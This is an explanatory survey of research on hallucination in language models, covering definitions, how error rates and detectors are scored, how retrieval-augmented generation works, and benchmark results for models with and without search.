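# Retrieval, uncertainty estimates and adversarial prompts against AI hallucination

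## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large collections of text and generate new text in response to a request. Before these chatbots existed, researchers working on translation and summarization used the word for output that departed from the source text. Its use later spread to false claims about the world, as models began to answer questions without a source text.

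Three approaches to the problem have developed in parallel. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a question and has the model answer from them. Uncertainty quantification scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, for instance by measuring how much the model's answers differ when it gets the same question several times. Adversarial prompting means writing or searching for inputs that are likely to make a model hallucinate, such as questions that rest on a false assumption, to find its faults.

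Detection means flagging an error, and mitigation means preventing or correcting it, though usage varies. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "mitigation" only for repairs to finished output and "prevention" for changes to training. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses "mitigation" for both, and for retrieval. The wider sense is more useful because a retrieved document often helps prevent errors before there is any output to repair. The document can also help detect errors if someone checks a finished answer against it. An uncertainty score only detects errors unless a system acts on it by looking up the answer or declining to give one, which researchers call abstention. Adversarial prompting shows developers where a model fails but doesn't correct the failures by itself.

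### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the most likely tokens. The pick also depends on a random seed, so the same question can get different answers. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. Because the model is trained on human prose, the sentences it is likely to produce are grammatical and sound confident, whether or not they are true.

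In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays are arbitrary, in that no pattern in other facts lets a model work one out, and the paper derives a lower bound on errors from this. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. Now use the model as a judge of validity: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

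error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ tends to be small after ordinary training. Where the judge can do little better than guess, the model must therefore produce many errors. A related bound is easier to picture: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

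This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, but it does not make hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, which fits them to a large body of text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead.

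A model may get a fact wrong because the fact was missing from its training text, appeared there too rarely for the model to reproduce it reliably, or has changed since the developers gathered the text. The fact may also be in the model's memory, meaning what it can recall from training without documents, but the wording of the question draws out something else. In a standard example of this error from psychology, many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. A document can supply a missing fact or update an old one, but if the model already has the right fact, a better question may be enough.

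### Factuality and faithfulness

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied source does not support, whether or not it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hallucination tests, illustrates the difference with a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is a faithfulness error even though it is true, while "Mars" is faithful to the document but factually wrong.

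An answer is grounded when an identifiable source contains its claims. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the source. The detail may well be right, but a reader who assumes the whole answer comes from the source has no warning that this part does not. A grounded answer is also only as good as its source. A careful summary of an outdated medical guideline is faithful but may still be dangerous.

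HalluLens draws its main line elsewhere. Bang and colleagues speak of hallucination only where the output conflicts with something the model had access to: an "intrinsic" hallucination is inconsistent with the input, an "extrinsic" one with the training data. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a year later the model still names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false, but it matches the training data, so HalluLens does not count it. A description of the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, does count. (Other authors use the same two words differently. For Alansari and Luqman, an extrinsic hallucination is an addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts.)

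The argument for this narrower definition is that the two errors need different remedies. A model that learned to decline would no longer describe the bookstore, but only newer information can correct the Olympics answer. The definition is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can seldom inspect training data. HalluLens instead uses questions drawn from Wikipedia, assuming that developers trained on it, and made-up names, assuming that the training text contains nothing about them. For the reader, an outdated claim is also as false as an invented one. The wider definition, which covers both, is better for judging retrieval, since supplying newer facts is a large part of what retrieval is for.

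### Errors that persist and errors that depend on the wording

Another way to sort errors is to repeat the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions about how to answer, and five settings for picking tokens. None of the variants adds a hint.

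If the model answers any variant correctly, the mistake is a wording-dependent error, which the paper calls a "semantic illusion" after the Moses question. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, the mistake is a persistent error, which the paper calls "confabulation". If it answers none correctly but expresses doubt at least once, for example with "I don't know", the case is expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. They call an answer confident whenever it contains no stated doubt, regardless of the model's internal probabilities.

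These labels depend on the set of variants tested as well as on the model. Trying more wordings can turn a persistent error into a wording-dependent one but never the reverse, so the count of persistent errors is an upper limit on what the model cannot recall. In practice, the labels settle after about ten paraphrases. The instructions matter much more. Adding one that permits "I don't know" cut the persistent share of errors from 36% to 4%. An error can also be labelled wording-dependent through luck, because a single right answer is enough. On the typical wording-dependent question, only 13% to 17% of the variants succeeded, depending on the model, and guessing could do as well where a question has few plausible answers.

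Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 35% of them defined the term as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

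An influential line of work uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues apply the term to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training text. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers, so the two usages don't come from rival schools.

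| Answers when someone asks repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right on some later tries | Confabulation | "Semantic illusion" (wording-dependent error) |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation (persistent error) |
| A different wrong answer each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation (persistent error) |

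The two senses overlap only in the last row, where Kalai's birthday would belong if no rewording produced the right date. Both senses remain in use. In April 2026, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still used "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that contradict one another. Readers therefore need to know which definition is meant before they can interpret a claim that a method "detects confabulations".

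### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score, and researchers usually measure a detector's quality by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

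AUROC depends only on how a detector's scores rank the answers. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. AUROC also ignores how common errors are, even though the error rate strongly affects what share of alarms are false. For example, a detector might catch 80% of wrong answers and flag 20% of right ones at a given threshold. Among 1,000 answers of which 500 are wrong, it raises 400 justified alarms and 100 false ones. If only 20 are wrong, it raises 16 justified alarms and 196 false ones.

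### What a hallucination rate is a rate of

The main figure reported for models themselves is usually a "hallucination rate", and its value depends on the denominator. If a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 30, its 10 errors are 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 it attempted, and 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly.

Published hallucination rates divide the number of errors by one of three denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides by all questions and also reports the error rate among attempted questions. HalluLens divides by attempted questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions, divides by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones. For example, an answer of "25" where the reference answer is 24.8 counts as partly correct, so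 it adds to the denominator but not to the number of errors.

Real counts show how much the choice matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of responses not correct |
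|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The newer model does better on every version, but its lead is 22 points on one and about 65 on another. Sometimes the ranking reverses. In the HalluLens test of short questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 45% of its attempts and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 48%. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama gave wrong answers to about 8% of all questions and GPT-4o to 43%. Neither error rate alone shows the share of questions answered correctly, which was 53% for GPT-4o and 9% for Llama.

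Dividing errors by the responses that were not correct can give a knowledgeable model a high hallucination rate even when it makes few errors, because the denominator shrinks as the model gets more right. In the AA-Omniscience paper, GPT-5 at its high setting has a hallucination rate of 81%, but it answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its errors were about 49% of all responses. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. About 12% of its responses must then be wrong, which makes its hallucination rate nearly 60% by the leaderboard's definition. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and a model that knows little can reach such a figure by declining nearly every question it would get wrong.

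The number of answers counted as hallucinated is also open to dispute. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an exact match because the list of accepted answers omits it, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. HalluLens has another language model grade the answers and counts an answer as hallucinated if the grader cannot verify it. The grader is correct about 96% of the time.

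## How retrieval grounds an answer and how much it helps

A language model computes each next token from the text so far, and retrieval adds passages to that text. Suppose a user asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, a 1970s American television series. Without documents, the model can use only what it learned in training, and it may have learned the name poorly or not at all. If the software first finds a passage that names the player and puts it in the prompt, the right name becomes a likely continuation, even for a model that never learned it. The user can also open the passage and check the answer.

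### From documents to a cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and later systems mostly follow the same steps. They split Wikipedia's articles, as of December 2018, into 21 million passages of 100 words with no overlap. A short passage can match one question closely and takes up little room in the prompt. But splitting can separate a sentence from the context it needs. For example, a sentence that begins "He also played on" is of little use if the name is in the previous passage.

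An encoder, a neural network that reads text and outputs a fixed-length list of numbers, then turns each passage into a vector. A second encoder does the same for the question. Lewis and colleagues took both from the Dense Passage Retriever, whose developers had trained it to find passages containing the answers to questions. The measure of closeness is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A passage can therefore score well without sharing the question's wording. Since the passage vectors don't depend on the question, the system computes them once and stores them in an index.

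For each question, the system retrieves the passages with the highest inner products. Comparing the question with all 21 million passages would be slow, so the index uses an approximate search, which is much faster but can miss a close match. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten passages per question during training.

Many systems then re-rank this shortlist. The two encoders process the question and passage separately, which makes them fast but crude. A re-ranker processes the two together, so it is better at distinguishing a passage about who played on a theme song from one about who wrote it. It is too slow for millions of passages but can handle a few dozen. Lewis and colleagues left this step out, and their system still correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 41.5% for a system that re-ranked. The two systems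 also produced their answers differently, so the comparison shows only that good results were possible without a re-ranker.

The software then joins the passages to the question, and the model generates an answer from the combined text. In current systems, the prompt often includes an instruction to name a source after each claim. The model usually generates these citations token by token, like the rest of the answer, which does not guarantee that the source supports the claim.

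Developers can update the information the system uses by editing the indexed documents, without retraining the model, according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025).

### The formula and its two factors

Lewis and colleagues write the process as a single probability. For a question x and a possible answer y,

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z.

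The retriever computes p(z|x), the weight that passage z gets for this question. This weight is proportional to e raised to the inner product of the two vectors, so a passage whose inner product is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The generator, the model that writes the answer, computes p(y|x, z), the probability that it produces y after reading the question and passage z.

Suppose the retriever returns three passages with inner products of 5, 4 and 3. Their weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the generator would give the right name with probability 0.9 from the top passage, 0.5 from the next and 0.1 from the last, the right name has a total probability of about 0.73. Because the formula multiplies each passage's weight by the generator's probability, even the best passage adds little to this total if the retriever gives it a weight near zero or the generator misreads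 it.

The generator's factor depends on what the model learned in training as well as on the passage. On Natural Questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. An extractive system, which can only copy a span of text from a passage, would have scored zero in those cases. A user who opened the passages would not have found these correct answers stated in them.

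A variant of the formula lets every token draw on a different passage. It takes the weighted sum separately for each token and then multiplies the results:

p(y|x) ≈ Π Σ p(z|x) × p(yᵢ|x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, the product runs over the tokens, and the sum runs over the passages. Lewis and colleagues tracked the passage weights as this variant wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. When it produced the word "Sun", the weight moved to a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises*, and for *A Farewell to Arms* it moved to another passage. After the first word of each title, the weights evened out again. The same generator could complete the title from "The Sun" without any documents, so the passages seem to have prompted the choice of book, while the rest of the title seems to have come from what the generator learned in training.

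This training does not require labels showing the right passage for each question. It raises the probability of the correct answer, which it can do by giving more weight to passages from which the generator gets that answer. Lewis and colleagues adjusted the generator and the question encoder but froze the passage encoder, because changing it would have meant recomputing the index. However, the system started with the Dense Passage Retriever, which had already been trained on labeled passages from two of the four question sets in the evaluation.

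The early gains were large for the size of the model. With a generator of 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 34.5% correctly. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one without. They found the clue with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the clue without it more factual in 7.1%.

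Current systems usually put several passages into one long prompt instead of computing the sum, and the model's internal processing determines how much each passage affects the answer. The formula still helps locate a fault because it separates whether the right passage was retrieved from how the model used it.

### When the model runs the search

A single lookup fails when the question lacks the words that would find the answer. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), a set of factuality tests, includes a question whose answer is the sum of the birth years of three boxers at the 1960 Olympics. The question describes one as the British boxer who beat Vazik Kazarian, and the other two in similar ways. A page that gives the British boxer's birth year need not mention Kazarian, so its vector may be far from the question's.

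Many current systems therefore let the model direct the search. The developers connect it to a search tool, and the model writes a query. The software runs the query and adds the results to the model's input. The model then opens a page, writes another query or answers. For the boxers, it might search for Kazarian's match, find the winner's name, search for that name and note the year, then do the same for the other two. Each query can use what the earlier ones found, and the number of rounds depends on the question.

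Errors can build up along such a chain. The boxer question requires three names and three years. If a model has an independent 95% chance of finding each of these six facts, it gets all six right only about 74% of the time. DeepSearchQA focuses on this problem. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, its 900 tasks cover 17 fields and ask for complete lists of answers, and each step depends on the success of the one before.

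### Short answers with and without search

The FACTS suite scores models with and without a search tool. Its "Parametric" part has 2,104 trivia questions that models must answer from memory. Its "Search" part has 1,884 questions for which models can search the web, all using the same search tool. The scores below date from the launch in December 2025. The first four rows come from the accompanying paper, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), and the last comes from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the paper.

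| Model | Right from memory | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so a row doesn't show how a model's score changes when search is added. The search questions are meant to be hard even with web access, so the gap between the columns probably understates what search adds. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from declined questions, which matters for a figure as low as 30.6%.

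The best of these five models leads the worst by 46 points from memory and by 20 with search. Search makes up for much of what a model can't recall, but it helps some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second from memory and last with search. Its successor made 55% fewer errors on the search part and 35% fewer on the memory part. All five models now have successors, so the table is more useful for judging the value of search than for choosing a system today.

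With web search, GPT-5-thinking correctly answers 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of simpler lookups. About 3% of the test's reference answers are estimated to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites this score as a reason to build a harder test.

### Long answers that must cite their sources

HalluHard, released in February 2026, tests models in conversations like those people have when they consult a chatbot about a serious matter. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with 5 to 30. Each conversation has three turns. After the tested model's first and second answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question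 based on the conversation so far. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source in the text for its factual claims.

Fan and colleagues then check up to five claims from each answer, except in programming, where a judge model reads the whole response and looks for packages or functions that don't exist. The judge for the other three subjects writes a search query for each claim, fetches five candidate sources and assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it searches again, for at most five rounds. It opens web pages and PDF files in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.

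The judge checks each claim for two kinds of failure, and either one makes the claim a hallucination. A reference failure means that the cited source doesn't exist or that its details are wrong. A content failure means that the source doesn't fully support the claim. In one content failure, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time.

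To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge matched their joint verdicts on 87.9%. An older automatic checker, which uses only the snippets on a search results page, matched 81.8%. On whether the reference was correct, the judge matched the students' joint verdicts 97.0% of the time. With about one content verdict in eight open to question, the judge is accurate enough to measure large differences between models but not small ones.

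Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. The benefit varied greatly by subject.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
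| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

In these rates, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain it, so 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. Without search, the models also had to cite from memory, including details such as the year of a court decision, which few human experts could do. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better citing. The average also mixes two units, since the programming rate counts whole responses and the others count single claims.

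Search didn't help in two cells of the table: GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on programming. Both rates are slightly higher with search, but the legal figures rest on at most 1,500 claims each and the programming figures on 600 responses, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The results do rule out a large benefit like the one in medicine. On programming, GPT-5.2-thinking improved with search in all four languages tested.

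For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately.

| Failure on research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content the source does not support | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search nearly solved the problem of wrong references for both models, because a search result comes with a real title and address that the model only has to copy. Making sure the source supports the claim is harder. With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking cited a correct source more than nine times in ten, yet about half of its claims went beyond what their sources support. Such a claim may be worse for a reader than an invented reference, because a quick check of the link finds a real paper on the right topic.

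Fan and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the models' limited access to sources. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the judge could open but the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has read only an abstract or a snippet has to fill in the rest. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open. The 22-point gap between them may therefore be due as much to their choice of sources as to how closely each model sticks to what it reads.

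Both of these models have successors, and the test lacks search results for some other models of its time. Fan and colleagues could not score Google's Gemini models with search because their judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned. They tested the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, only without search because the providers' interfaces didn't offer it.

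### What else moved the rate

The test also covered several models without search, and their averages ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Temperature made little difference. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1.

Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. On legal cases, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, which search had not done. The rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. More reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more references, and each added claim could be wrong.

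In the three subjects that require citations, the rate also rose from turn to turn. The model reads the whole conversation before each answer, so a reference it invented earlier becomes part of the text it works from, much like a retrieved document. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answers appeared again later, depending on the model. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because those conversations start with a broad request and narrow to a particular function or bug.

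### Obscure facts and invented ones

A high hallucination rate on HalluHard could mean that the models made things up freely or that they struggled to recall obscure details. To test this, Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions. In two fields, art and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for invented ones. A model might have to give the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, or name the gallery for the invented work "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". The obscure research papers had fewer than 50 citations.

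The models hallucinated more on the obscure items and declined more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains nothing consistent about an invented title, but just enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. A guess about a real painting also has some chance of being right, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Reasoning again affected the models differently. With it, GPT-5.2 declined more often, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often.

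Retrieval can help with the obscure painting because a gallery has a page about it somewhere, and a search that finds the page can replace the model's guess with a fact. The invented painting has no such page, so a search can at best return nothing, or pages about other paintings, and leave the model to say that it found nothing about it.

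## Why answers with retrieved documents still go wrong

A search for the invented painting can't succeed, but retrieval also fails on questions that documents do answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question that says the "Page Not Found" error code is named after room 404 of a famous laboratory and asks which laboratory it was. The expected answer is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where the web began. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web there, has called the story a myth, so a system could give a wrong answer even if it repeated its source exactly.

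The answer can go wrong at six points.

| Point of failure | What could happen to this question |
|---|---|
| The collection lacks the right document | No document mentions the room |
| The search misses the document | It returns pages about repairing websites |
| The passages lack the answer | They explain what a 404 error is but not where the name comes from |
| Sources conflict | One page names CERN, and another page or the model's memory contradicts it |
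| The model misreads or over-extends a passage | It adds a year that the passage doesn't give |
| The document is wrong | A page tells the myth as fact |

### Missing documents and failed searches

A system may make a claim even when its collection lacks the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided, possibly because of the shared name "Luther".

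A larger collection leaves fewer questions unanswered but does not necessarily reduce errors. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions in the test. The company's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes, gave incomplete answers to 25% but hallucinated about twice as often.

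*Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a search can miss the right document when it is in the collection. The query may be sound but fail to bring up the evidence, or the query itself may be misdirected. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term with similar wording. A better search engine might have avoided that mistake. But when they asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The system would have had to work out before searching that the question depended on negligence.

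Changing the search method can help a lot, but no method is best everywhere. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested two retrievers with each of four models on 317 questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by comparing vectors. With the model Mixtral-8x7B, switching from BM25 to E5 cut the share of civil-law answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim from 41.1% to 13.7%. With GPT-5 on data protection law, the same switch raised the share from 20.1% to 36.2%.

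Another remedy is to prepare the documents better. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and the parent section to each provision, which restores context lost when a document is split. A language model then judges every provision that passes a keyword filter, not just the top search results. STARA answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with about two thirds for the best standard RAG system. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

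### Relevant passages that lack the answer

A page explaining that a 404 error means a missing web page is highly relevant to the room question, but it doesn't name a laboratory, so it isn't sufficient to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text.

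Retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question only if it supplies every link in the reasoning. For example, a passage stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to establish where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Contradictory text is insufficient unless it also helps distinguish between the possible answers. Checking for sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can do it before the model responds.

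Joren and colleagues automated this check by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. The model had to list and answer the sub-questions before deciding. It matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler check, which looks for the correct answer word for word in the passages, matched 81% and requires knowing that answer in advance.

The automatic check found sufficient passages for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, a test set that comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only 45% in Musique, where answers combine several facts. Raising the limit on passage length from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient passages, and raising it to 10,000 added almost nothing.

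Joren and colleagues then ran five models on the 115 hand-labeled cases, 63 with sufficient passages and 52 without.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Declined, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
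| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

These percentages are based on few questions. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers with sufficient passages and eight without, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave two with sufficient passages and 19 without. Better passages would probably have prevented most of Claude's wrong answers. For GPT-4o, they would mainly have led to right answers on questions it had declined to answer. All five models date from 2024 and have successors.

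Documents also make models less likely to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. This is an improvement when the documents contain the answer, but the models also answered more often when the documents didn't contain it. According to Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions whose documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

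### Declining or searching again

Declining every question for which the passages are insufficient would prevent some errors, but it would also lose many correct answers. On the standard question sets, the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes because they had the missing fact in memory and sometimes because a yes-or-no question allowed a lucky guess.

Joren and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the chance of a wrong answer from two signals. The first is a smaller model's yes-or-no label for whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. The second is the answering model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The system declines to answer when the estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold, which developers can raise to get more answers or lower to get fewer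 errors.

Combining a model's confidence with a label for whether the retrieved documents were sufficient to answer the question raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the model answered. On HotPotQA, a set of multi-step questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% over using confidence alone when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where the regression combining the two signals gave the sufficiency label no weight.

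Training a model to decline worked worse. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with documents, replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know". On Musique, its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%, whether they chose the 400 at random or from questions with insufficient documents. Training on the original answers alone had stopped the model from declining at all, and the 400 replacements restored only a little of that behavior.

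Searching again can find an answer when a system would otherwise decline to give one. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that searches in several rounds, as in the boxer example. After each round, the product compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing, and searches for that.

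Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard RAG. On a set of 824 questions, the system answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections. The system also plans its searches and rewrites queries, so the gain can't be attributed to the sufficiency check alone.

### Right passages, wrong answers

A model can answer incorrectly even when the retrieved passage contains the answer. In one case from Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

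*FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 errors from one RAG system by cause. Failed retrieval caused 32.5% of them, and in another 31.0% the system had the correct evidence but still answered wrongly. On trivia questions, failed retrieval caused 47% of errors, while questions that combine several facts produced more reasoning errors.

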